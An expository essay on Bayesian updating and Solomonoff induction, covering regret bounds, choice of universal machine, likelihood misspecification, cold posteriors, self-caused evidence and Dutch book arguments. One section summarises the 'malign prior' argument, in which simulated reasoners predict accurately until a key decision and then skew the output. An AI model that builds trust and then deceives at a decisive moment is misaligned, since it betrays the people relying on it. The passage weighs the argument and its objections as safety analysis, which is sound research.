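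If a Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of one in a thousand, its total log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most about 10 bits. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and an agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/1000 and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each flip shifts the odds towards the true hypothesis by about 0.19 bits on average, so the two hypotheses become equally probable after about 53 flips. With an initial weight of one in a million, this takes about 106 flips. After a few hundred flips, agents that started with these two weights make practically the same forecasts.

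Early on, though, the prior matters a great deal. After 30 typical flips, the first agent still gives heads a probability of only about 0.51, which the bound allows. A forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses one bit per flip, so its regret after ten flips is at most ten bits against any hypothesis. A ten-bit guarantee is therefore uninformative for the first ten flips.

The same reasoning applies to two agents with different priors on the same hypothesis class. If the weights they give each hypothesis never differ by more than a factor of a thousand, their total losses differ by at most about 10 bits. Agents that choose actions have no such guarantee, because a bad prior can keep them from trying the actions that would correct it.

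### Weights from program length

Solomonoff induction weights infinitely many hypotheses by the lengths of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a given universal machine print it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence.

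Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, number the hypotheses in a fixed list and give hypothesis i the prior weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of i, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. By the usual convention, no program is the beginning of another, so a random string of bits can start with at most one of these programs. It starts with a given K-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so the weights sum to at most one. The regret bound is minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight, which is K. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to specify can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data.

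For a computable sequence, the bound also limits the inductor's errors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, add up the probabilities that the inductor gives to the wrong bit at each step. If a k-bit program prints the sequence, the sum is at most about k ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit program. The bound on loss also limits errors because 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), where p is the probability given to the correct bit.

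The guarantee covers the whole sequence but can fail for the part of interest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a forecaster who sees two interleaved streams, one recording whether the sun has risen each day and the other carrying unrelated information from a black box. The sun always rises, and the forecast probability of the next sunrise tends to one, but on some black-box streams it does so so slowly that the errors add up to infinity. Multiplying the daily forecasts then gives a probability of zero that the sun will rise forever.

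This is consistent with the regret bound. One hypothesis in the class is that the sun always rises and the black box flips fair coins. The mixture's regret against this hypothesis is bounded, so its errors about the sun can keep accumulating only if it also predicts the black box better than chance, by enough to offset them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that every computable probability distribution assigns such streams probability zero.

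### Which machine?

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Any program for V will run on U with the interpreter in front of it. The inductor based on U therefore loses at most about c bits more than the one based on V, whatever the data. Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the machine is the only parameter in Solomonoff's mixture, and that induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

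The theorem applies to two machines fixed before the sequence is chosen. If the machines can be chosen after the sequence, it sets no limit on how much the sequence's complexity differs between them. For example, given a sequence of 1,000 coin flips and an ordinary universal machine U, we can build a machine V that reads the first bit of its input, prints exactly those flips if the bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input as a program for U. V is also universal. The 1,000 flips have complexity 1 on V and about 1,000 on U, while the complexity of any other sequence is at most one bit higher on V than on U. Sterkenburg stresses that the gap between two machines on a given sequence can be "literally anything". For two machines fixed in advance, however, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

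The same trick changes predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts two kinds of machine for predicting what follows a run of zeros. Endless zeros have the shortest program on "natural" machines, but on "gruesome" ones a sequence of zeros that later turns into ones has a shorter program. Suppose a natural machine U gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1 and eleven zeros 0.09. A gruesome machine prints ten zeros and then ones forever if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise behaves like U. After ten zeros, U gives another zero a probability of 0.9, while the gruesome machine gives it about 0.08.

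| | Natural machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ten zeros | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Forecast that the next bit is zero | 0.90 | 0.045 / 0.55 = 0.08 |
| Loss on the first ten zeros | 3.32 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Loss if the next bit is zero | 0.15 bits | 3.61 bits |
| Total loss | 3.47 bits | 4.47 bits |

An eleventh zero eliminates the gruesome program, and from then on the two machines make the same forecasts. Their total losses differ by one bit, the length of the gruesome machine's interpreter for U. But their forecasts for the eleventh step were nearly opposite, and a designer could have put the switch after ten thousand zeros instead. The small difference in total loss is therefore little help to someone who has to make a single decision at the step where the forecasts disagree.

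In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the choice of universal Turing machine a big open question with no answer in sight. Ebtekar and colleagues credit the same paper with showing that, for any fixed length and any probability distribution over sequences of that length, some universal prior assigns those sequences the same probabilities.

### Is simplicity doing the work?

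Defenders of Solomonoff induction connect it with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, so a sequence that a short program can produce gets a high probability. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, credits Solomonoff with completing the Bayesian framework through a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of model class and prior. On this view, a general principle of reasoning selects the prior from among the many options.

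Sterkenburg replies with a representation theorem, which shows that different descriptions pick out the same set of objects, here the Solomonoff predictors for all universal machines. These predictors are usually described by feeding a machine fair coin flips, which makes every short program more probable than every longer one. By the theorem, biased coins give exactly the same set, and each predictor that one machine produces from fair flips is also produced by some other machine from biased ones. With a biased coin, a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. If the coin lands 1 with probability 0.9, a program of ten 1s has probability 0.35 and a program of two 0s has probability 0.01.

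The theorem also describes Solomonoff predictors without random programs, as Bayesian mixtures over all the lower semicomputable hypotheses, with any computable weights that are positive and sum to at most one. Swapping the weights of a ten-bit hypothesis and a thousand-bit one would still give a Solomonoff predictor. That predictor would still converge on every computable sequence, because convergence depends on dominance, which requires only a positive weight on each hypothesis. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why these predictors succeed.

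Swapping the weights raises the regret bound against the ten-bit hypothesis from 10 bits to 1,000. Simplicity thus determines which hypotheses can be learned with low regret, and a defender of simplicity priors can fairly say that little else matters to a finite learner. But low regret against short hypotheses helps only if short hypotheses in the chosen language tend to predict the data well. Neither the bound nor the theorem supports that assumption about the world.

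Requiring a prior to favor simplicity also constrains it less than it seems to. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for any distribution, one can design a code that gives the most probable sequences the shortest descriptions, so the prior follows Occam's razor in that code's language. They conclude that simplicity looks like a catch-all term for whatever preferences we happen to have.

One common complaint about Solomonoff induction is that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. The usual reply is that all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Another common complaint is that no program can compute the prior, and the usual reply is that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that nobody can give both replies, because the approximations need not converge.

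The argument builds on Putnam's construction of a sequence that defeats a given computable predictor. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability. The three-coin agent, for example, gives endless alternation of heads and tails a probability of zero at every stage. A second agent has the same three coins plus an alternation hypothesis. If the flips do alternate, the second agent becomes nearly certain that they always will, so the two end up disagreeing as much as two agents can, despite seeing the same data. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement.

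If we admitted only approximations that agree about what is impossible, they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth also considers a reasoner who holds the true Solomonoff prior and uses approximations only to report it. But a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to hold the true Solomonoff prior.

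I think the dilemma is right about objectivity, but the regret bound still holds for a computable mixture against every hypothesis it includes. To guard against a particular rival, an agent can add it to its class with a weight of one half, and the agent's total log loss will then never exceed the rival's by more than one bit.

### Simplicity relative to what an observer knows

Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to an observer by giving their universal machine an extra input tape, q, which holds everything the observer can look up. A hypothesis is simple if a short program can produce it with the help of q. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but an observer with internet access can get it with a download command of about thirty characters, or 240 bits. More storage does not always help, because in a library of every possible book, the directions to a given volume would be as long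 as the volume itself.

Write M^q(x) for the probability that this machine prints something beginning with x when its program is random. Now let p be the code of a rival predictor, and let M^{p,q}(x) be the same probability when the machine can read p as well. The information that p holds about the data, beyond what the observer already has, is

MI^q(p : x) = log( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) )

Ebtekar and colleagues bound the regret of an observer's inductor relative to a rival whose program is p. On data x, the regret is at most a constant plus the number of bits of loss the inductor would save if it could read p. An inductor that can read p can also run it, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant number of bits. The loss of an inductor without p therefore exceeds the rival's by at most that constant plus the bits p would have saved.

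This improves on the bound based on program length, which gives no guarantee against a rival whose code includes an endless supply of random digits, because such a rival has infinite complexity. The new bound stays small in this case because random digits carry hardly any information about the data. A companion theorem shows that a program of r bits, however cleverly it searches and even if it uses random numbers, can generate rivals that have, on average, at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what the observer has.

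The vantage point limits the total damage from a reasonable reference machine, but it does not settle what to forecast at the eleventh step. If the gruesome machine is the reference machine, it still gives half its weight to the switch after ten zeros, whatever is on the tape. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that an observer with a better computer can store an interpreter for it in q, and that one can choose a reference machine that keeps all their constants small. The gruesome machine meets that condition, because it adds only a bit or so to each constant. A worse machine might require a thousand-bit password before reading the tape, which would make the constant about a thousand bits.

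The emeralds are a harder test because "green until a given day, then blue" is a short program for anyone with a calendar, since picking out one day among 10,000 takes only about 13 bits. An observer who can read the web has easy access to "green" because people have written about green things for centuries and hardly ever about grue ones. The tape therefore stores the habits of past reasoners, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove, in their no-free-lunch argument about past tasks, that earlier success cannot justify a bias towards the same habits. Their guarantee concerns only the inductor's performance relative to rivals that the observer could realistically have used. This answers an objection to the choice of method, but it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

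The phrase "could realistically have used" is also broader than it sounds. The theory ignores running time, so a predictor that nobody could find in practice may count as accessible. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models.

### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

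A universal prior also gives weight to hypotheses that contain intelligent beings, and in 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of these beings might try to influence the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the steps. A short program can simulate a whole universe, because the prior does not penalize running time, and intelligent life may evolve there. The inhabitants could work out that their universe is a hypothesis in someone else's predictor, arrange for accurate output until an important decision comes up, and then skew it. The program needs no extra code for this, since the inhabitants devise the plan themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might specify such a universe, while the observations surrounding an important decision would contain at least a million. Xu also lists objections: the inhabitants may not control the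 places from which the program reads its output, simulating other worlds would use up their resources, and groups with different aims might cancel one another out. The reply to the first is that hypotheses without manipulators also need complicated instructions for finding the right data. The regret bound limits the total loss from false predictions, but a manipulator may need only one badly timed error. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not treat itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth still thinks the conditions are demanding, since the manipulators must arise early in a simple universe, command enormous computing power and care about worlds they can never visit. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an expected intervention fails to happen.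 Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and that the argument may or may not carry over to the approximations that a real machine could run.

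## What does the likelihood assume about the data?

The likelihood specifies what counts as an observation, how noisy the observations are and how they depend on one another. These assumptions determine how an agent interprets the data, and agents with different priors come to agree only if they interpret the data in the same way.

Suppose a friend flips the coin out of the agent's sight. If the friend calls out heads, heads, tails, the agent's weights on the biases 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 become 0.107, 0.571 and 0.321, as before. If the friend reveals only that at least two of the three flips were heads, the weights become 0.078, 0.5 and 0.422, because three heads are now possible too. Now suppose the friend repeats the three flips until a set contains exactly two heads, and reports only that set. The coin will eventually produce such a set whatever its bias, and the three possible orders are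 always equally likely, so a report of heads, heads, tails should not change the weights. Since this report is identical to the one in the first case, the agent can learn correctly from it only if its likelihood describes how the friend chose what to report.

### Training losses as likelihoods

People who train neural networks rarely write down a likelihood, but they usually choose one when they choose a loss function, the score that training minimises. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is log loss on the correct label. The network that minimises it over a training set has the highest likelihood under a categorical model, in which each label is an independent draw from the probabilities the network gives for that input. Training often adds a penalty on large weights. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020)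 shows that if this penalty is minus the logarithm of a prior, divided by the number of training examples, then the network with the lowest loss also has the highest posterior probability.

For numerical targets the usual loss is squared error. Suppose the target y equals the network's prediction f plus noise from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

−ln L(y | f) = (y − f)² / 2σ² + a term that does not depend on f

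so the prediction with the smallest squared error has the highest likelihood. The value of σ makes no difference to which prediction fits best, but it makes a large difference to the posterior. Say one hypothesis predicts a reading of 10, another predicts 12, and the instrument shows 10.5. With σ = 1, the reading favours the first hypothesis by about 2.7 to one. With σ = 0.5, it does so by about 55 to one. Halving σ has the same effect on the odds as entering the reading four times.

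The likelihood also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the instrument shows 20, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 favours a prediction of 12 over one of 10 by about 66 million to one, although both are far from the reading. Under a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which makes large errors less improbable, the ratio is only about seven to one. Computing a posterior from squared errors therefore assumes that large errors almost never happen.

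*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested the Gaussian assumption in deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each action. The network learns from temporal difference errors, the differences between its current estimate and a revised one based on the reward just received and its estimate for the next step. Bayesian versions usually assume that these errors are normally distributed. In many benchmark games, most rewards are zero and successive estimates share the same future rewards, which weakens one old argument for the assumption, that a sum of many rewards should be roughly normal. The researchers trained agents in 19 simple environments and tested the errors against the best-fitting normal distribution. The test rejected normality in every environment. It also rejected the logistic distribution, which earlier work had proposed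 instead. The error distributions differed so much between environments that a single likelihood would probably not suit them all.

A more accurate likelihood produced worse agents. When the team fitted the likelihood to the errors of agents that had already learned a game, new agents using it scored well below agents with the same prior and a Gaussian likelihood, and in one game they learned nothing. The team had predicted problems because the likelihood is also the training loss. The fitted distributions have sharp peaks, which are hard to optimise, and errors early in training are much more spread out than the fitted distribution.

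### Independence and double counting

The coin agent multiplies the probabilities of its three flips, which is correct only if the flips are independent given the bias. If someone enters the same three flips twice, and the agent treats them as six independent flips, each likelihood is squared. The weights on the three biases move to about 0.04, 0.59 and 0.37, and the forecast for heads rises from 0.554 to 0.583. If the same three flips were entered a hundred times, the agent would favour the 0.75 coin over the fair one by about 65,000 to one.

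Bayes' rule does not require independence. For any two pieces of data,

L(x₁, x₂ | h) = L(x₁ | h) · L(x₂ | x₁, h)

If x₂ is a copy of x₁, every hypothesis assigns x₂ probability 1 given x₁. The second factor in the likelihood is therefore 1, and x₂ does not change the weights. Using L(x₂ | h) as that factor is a mistake.

Partial copies are harder to spot. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian controller for systems that combine several language models and software tools, and warn that repeated tool calls can give correlated evidence. In one of their examples, a programming assistant's controller tracks the probability that a piece of code will pass all its tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checking model approves 90% of good code and 30% of bad code, and the controller starts at even odds. One approval raises the probability to 0.75. A second,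 independent approval would raise it to 0.9, but if the second checker is the same model with the same blind spots, the right answer may still be 0.75. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest tempering the likelihood, pooling evidence in ways that allow for dependence, and passing the decision to someone else when the posterior is fragile. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 gives exactly 0.75 when the two checkers are identical but discards half the evidence when they are independent, so the controller still needs a rough estimate of how dependent its sources are.

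The usual justification for treating data as independent given a hypothesis is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable for an agent if the agent assigns the same probability to every reordering of it. The coin agent gives a probability of 0.109 to heads, heads, tails, and also to heads, tails, heads and to tails, heads, heads. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if an agent's probabilities for an endless sequence of heads and tails are exchangeable, they match those of a mixture of coins with fixed biases, whose flips are independent given the bias. An agent whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the data can therefore reason as if there were an unknown bias.

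Exchangeable flips are generally not independent under the agent's own probabilities. The coin agent gives the first flip a 0.5 probability of heads. After seeing a head, it gives the second flip a 0.563 probability of heads, because the first is evidence about the bias. If the agent treated all the flips as independent, it could not learn anything about the next flip from earlier ones.

Exchangeability is also a substantive assumption, and it fails for a coin that wears down with use and for weather, where wet days tend to follow wet days. De Finetti's theorem also needs a sequence that could go on indefinitely. A shuffled pair of one red card and one black card is exchangeable, but the first card determines the second, which no mixture of independent draws can reproduce.

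### The cold posterior effect

In 2020 a puzzle about neural networks made the likelihood a practical concern. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the settings of its weights, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it. Researchers had often obtained better predictions by sharpening this posterior with a temperature T below 1:

posterior at temperature T ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

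At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At T = 0.01 it gives the posterior from a hundred copies of the dataset and a prior raised to the hundredth power, so it deliberately counts the same data many times. It differs from a tempered update only in that it also raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that with the usual Gaussian priors this only rescales the prior's variance.

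Wenzel and colleagues tested whether the true posterior really was worse. They used ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Their sampler follows the slope of the loss with added random noise, so in the long run it visits networks in proportion to their posterior probability. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were right on 88.2% of the test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Cooling the posterior below about T = 0.1 improved the averaged predictions markedly, and at T = 0.0001 they beat the single network's. A text classifier for film reviews also did best below T = 1, at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

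Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. They tested their sampler on small artificial problems, generating the data from the prior and the model so that T = 1 had to be best. The sampler's results were best at T = 1 and agreed with those of a slower, more exact method, so they concluded that inaccurate sampling was not the cause. They suspected the prior, because a typical network drawn from it assigned almost all images to the same few classes, but changing its variance did not remove the effect. They thought the likelihood was probably not the cause, since the same one works well in ordinary training.

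Aitchison argued that the likelihood was at fault after all, because it ignores how people assemble image collections. In a simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives the label "cat" a probability p for one labeller, the probability that all S choose "cat" is pˢ. The dataset records a single label, so the standard likelihood uses p and undercounts the evidence. A tempered update with power S corrects this. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, one labeller choosing "cat" favours the first network by 1.5 to one, while three labellers all choosing it favours that network by about 3.4 to one. The model matches practice only approximately, because the discarded images are also informative and standard training ignores them.

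Aitchison tested the theory's predictions on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each, drawing one sample of 12,500 images at random and another, curated sample from the images with the most agreement. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated sample, but by only about 20% on the random one. Aitchison also trained on images from CIFAR-10 that about 50 people had each labelled. The effect of cooling was strong with one label per image and almost vanished when the likelihood included all the labels. Deliberately adding wrong labels made the effect disappear and eventually reverse. These results support the theory, though some effect remained in the random galaxy sample, which Aitchison attributed to other causes.

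Data augmentation can also make the likelihood wrong. Networks are often trained on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one crop of a cat picture and 0.1 for another. If the crop is a random feature of the observation, the likelihood is the average of the two, 0.5, for a loss of one bit. Augmented training instead averages the two losses, which gives 1.74 bits, as if the probability were 0.3. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), a study that used much more exact sampling, concluded that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation" and that cold posteriors are not needed for near-optimal performance. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier removed augmentation, along with another technique that blurs the likelihood, and found a smaller gap, with accuracy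 of 87.8% at the best temperature against 87.1% at T = 1 and almost no difference in log loss. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites later work in which the effect persisted under a likelihood designed for augmented data, and says the conditions that produce it have been hard to pin down.

Recent work again suggests that the method of calculation may contribute to the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets, using four families of prior, temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, and no augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference. The effect was strong for methods that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian, but weak for those that train a group of networks and push their weights apart. Earlier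 work by two of the three researchers had shown that the independent-Gaussian approximation can exaggerate the uncertainty of predictions, which cooling then offsets. In reinforcement learning, van der Vaart and colleagues found the effect in their game-playing agents, and a prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks nearly closed the gap in three games.

These findings are compatible because the effect can have several causes. If the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact, no other temperature can do better on average than T = 1. A better score at T = 0.01 therefore shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which. Cheng and colleagues kept the prior's scale fixed and did not test the likelihood explanations, so their results do not count against Aitchison's. Tuning the temperature is a reasonable repair for a classifier, but it changes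 only how much weight the data get. It cannot correct a likelihood with the wrong shape, which can mislead an agent even with unlimited data.

### Are the agent's own actions evidence?

So far the data have come from outside the agent, but an agent that acts also has a record of its own actions. Treating that record as ordinary data leads to an error. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement has probability 1/2. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it, and a predictor learns from recordings of the expert without being told the arrangement.

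As a spectator, the predictor reasons well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and the prize is indeed there. Now let the predictor take the expert's place and choose by sampling from its own forecast. It picks box 1 on what amounts to a coin flip. If it adds this choice to its data in the same way, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain of box 2. The true probability is still 1/2, because the choice was made without the expert's knowledge.

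Later observations may not correct the delusion. In another of their examples, a machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. The table shows the factor by which one pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best.

| Result of the pull | Choice counted as evidence | Choice not counted |
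|---|---|---|
| Pays | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 |
| Does not pay | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 1/3 |

An agent that treats its own choices as evidence becomes more confident in an arm every time it pulls it, even when the arm gives no reward. In two of three sample runs of twenty pulls each, such an agent settled on a wrong arm. An agent that learned only from the rewards was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

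Ortega and colleagues explain the difference in terms of causes. The expert's choice carries information about the prize because it depends on where the prize is, whereas the predictor's choice does not. The predictor's choice should therefore count as an intervention, written do(a), which removes the causal link from the prize's location to the action. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 1/2 until the box is open. A chatbot faces the same problem when the text it continues includes its own earlier replies. In their imaginary example, a fast-food assistant accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, then brings up cheeseburgers again because it treats its own sentences as information about the menu.

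Many models of agents avoid the trap by construction. If every hypothesis predicts observations given the agent's actions, and assigns no probability to the actions themselves, then the actions cannot shift the weights. The difficulty arises when hypotheses generate both sides of the interaction, as a model of recorded human behaviour does. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a version of Solomonoff induction from such hypotheses, with the update

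w(h | history) ∝ w(h) · Π h(oₖ | earlier history, aₖ)

where aₖ is the agent's k-th action and oₖ is the world's response. The actions appear only as conditions, so the weights change when the world responds and at no other time. To act, the agent draws a hypothesis according to these weights and does what that hypothesis would do next.

This rule requires the designer to know which events the agent caused, and in what causal order. If opening a box placed the prize in it, the agent would be right to become certain, after choosing a box, that the prize was there. The rule also makes training more demanding. In the 2021 scheme, the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been in the situation the learner has reached. Recordings alone cannot provide these corrections, because they stop being relevant once the learner acts differently,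 and another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Ignoring one's own actions also makes it harder to learn how to act. Two hypotheses may predict all the same responses from the world but recommend different actions, and no response will then separate them. Ortega solves this with a random gate. At each point where an action is due, a coin flip decides whether the world shows the appropriate action or the agent must supply one, and the agent makes its forecast without knowing which will happen. If the agent has to act with probability ρ each time, the total expected KL divergence between the world's would-be actions and the agent's is at most

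ρ / (1 − ρ) · log(1/w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With ρ = 1/2, this is the familiar bound for pure prediction. With ρ = 0.9 it is nine times as large, since the agent sees fewer examples for each action it must produce. The guarantee lapses if the demonstrations are unrepresentative, for example if the world demonstrates the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the agent, or if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to act. It also promises neither high reward nor safety, because it only keeps the agent close to what the world would have done in its place.

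How much the distinction matters depends on what else the agent can observe. If its observations already reveal the hidden facts, as when the boxes are transparent, counting its own action as evidence changes nothing. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains, but large where observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more. The rule also assumes that the agent's choice carries no information the agent lacks. This assumption can fail if the agent is uncertain about its own workings and has to predict what it will do.

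## Why update by Bayes' rule, and what else could an agent do?

The axioms of probability constrain an agent's beliefs at any single moment, but not how those beliefs should change after an observation. The three-coin agent gives a first head a probability of 0.5 and two heads in a row a probability of 0.281, so by arithmetic alone the conditional probability of a second head given a first is 0.281/0.5, or 0.5625. Bayes' rule adds the requirement that the agent adopt 0.5625 as its forecast once it sees the first head. Philosophers call this step conditionalisation. The tempered agent, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/2, would forecast 0.533 instead without violating any axiom.

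### Bets at two times

The best-known argument for conditionalisation is that an agent who plans to update in any other way is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, David Lewis constructed the argument and Paul Teller first reported it, in 1973. The argument assumes that an agent considers a bet fair when its price equals the payout multiplied by the agent's probability of winning, and that the agent is willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

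Suppose the three-coin agent plans to ignore the first flip, so its forecast for the second will be 0.5 however the first lands. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent three bets before the first flip, each at a price the agent considers fair.

| Bet | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 if the first two flips are both heads | $45 |
| 2 | $90 if the first flip is tails | $45 |
| 3 | $10 if the first flip is heads | $5 |

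The agent has now paid $95. If the first flip is tails, it collects only the $90 from the second bet, so it loses $5. If the first flip is heads, it collects $10 from the third bet and still holds the first, which now pays $160 if the next flip is heads. Under its plan, it values that bet at half of $160, so it sells the bet back for $80. It has again received $90 in all, so it loses $5 whatever the second flip is.

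The first two bets together amount to paying $90 for a $160 bet on the second flip, with a refund if the first is tails. The agent buys this bet at its old conditional probability and sells it at its new, lower forecast. The third bet spreads the resulting loss over both outcomes. In general, if E is the evidence and A the event in question, the certain loss is

stake × P(E) × ( P(A | E) − planned probability of A )

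If the planned probability is too high, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet. The tempered agent, with its forecast of 0.533, would lose about $2.37 on the same stakes. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that this strategy cannot work against an agent that conditionalises.

An agent can avoid the loss by declining to bet, and a careless bookmaker might take the losing side. Many defenders therefore treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Before any flip, the agent's probabilities imply one price for a bet on the second flip if the first is heads, and its plan for updating implies a different price for the same bet.

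This reading depends on the agent having a plan. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker cannot set the prices without knowing in advance how the agent will deviate. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) shows how much this matters with the example of a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has struck one of four towns. She gives Panama City a probability of 60%, Pensacola 20%, Mobile 15% and Biloxi 5%, then asks a friend whether it struck Florida, where the first two towns are. If the answer is yes, Bayes' rule gives Panama City 75% and Pensacola 25%. Suppose her rule instead lets her adopt either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, with the same two options for Mobile and Biloxi if the answer is no. She never adopts the probabilities Bayes' rule gives, yet no bookmaker can guarantee a profit, because her prior is a weighted average of the posteriors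 she might adopt.

Pettigrew proves that, for any posterior that assigns probability 1 to the evidence, some rule of this kind permits it. The betting argument therefore rules out a fixed plan to deviate from Bayes' rule, but not a single update by an agent that had no such plan.

The bookmaker also needs a list of things the agent might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be the agent's evidence. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed that an agent that conditionalises can lose for certain when more than one item on the list can be true. Suppose a fair coin has landed twice, and the agent knows only that at least one flip was heads, so it gives two heads a probability of 1/3. A friend who saw both flips will name one that was heads. Whether the agent conditions on "the first flip was heads" or "the second flip was heads", its probability for two heads rises to 1/2. A bookmaker can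 therefore buy a bet that pays $60 on two heads from the agent for $20 and sell it back for $30 after the friend speaks, so the agent loses $10 however the coin landed.

As with the friend who reported flips selectively, the agent must account for how the friend chose what to say. If the friend picks a flip at random whenever both were heads, conditioning on "the friend named the first flip" leaves the probability of two heads at 1/3. This works because the possible reports do not overlap: the friend names only one flip even when both are heads. But to condition on the report, the agent must know what other reports it could have received.

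### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, judge updating plans by accuracy instead of money. A plan assigns a set of probabilities to each thing the agent might learn, and the best plan is the one with the best expected score before the evidence arrives. The score must be strictly proper, meaning that an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. Log loss has this property because the expected extra loss from using q when one's own probabilities are p is KL(p ‖ q), which is zero only if q equals p.

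The proof takes four steps.

1. List the possible items of evidence E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which the agent will learn. The expected loss of a plan is the sum, over these items, of P(Eᵢ) times the expected loss of the plan's response to Eᵢ, given that Eᵢ is true.
2. Given that Eᵢ is true, the agent's present probabilities for everything else are P(· | Eᵢ).
3. Because the score is strictly proper, the response with the lowest expected loss by those probabilities is P(· | Eᵢ) itself.
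4. The best plan therefore adopts P(· | Eᵢ) for every Eᵢ that has positive probability, which is what Bayes' rule prescribes.

If the three-coin agent forecasts a probability of heads of 0.5625 after a head and 0.4375 after a tail, its expected log loss on the second flip is 0.989 bits. If it ignores the first flip, its expected loss is exactly one bit.

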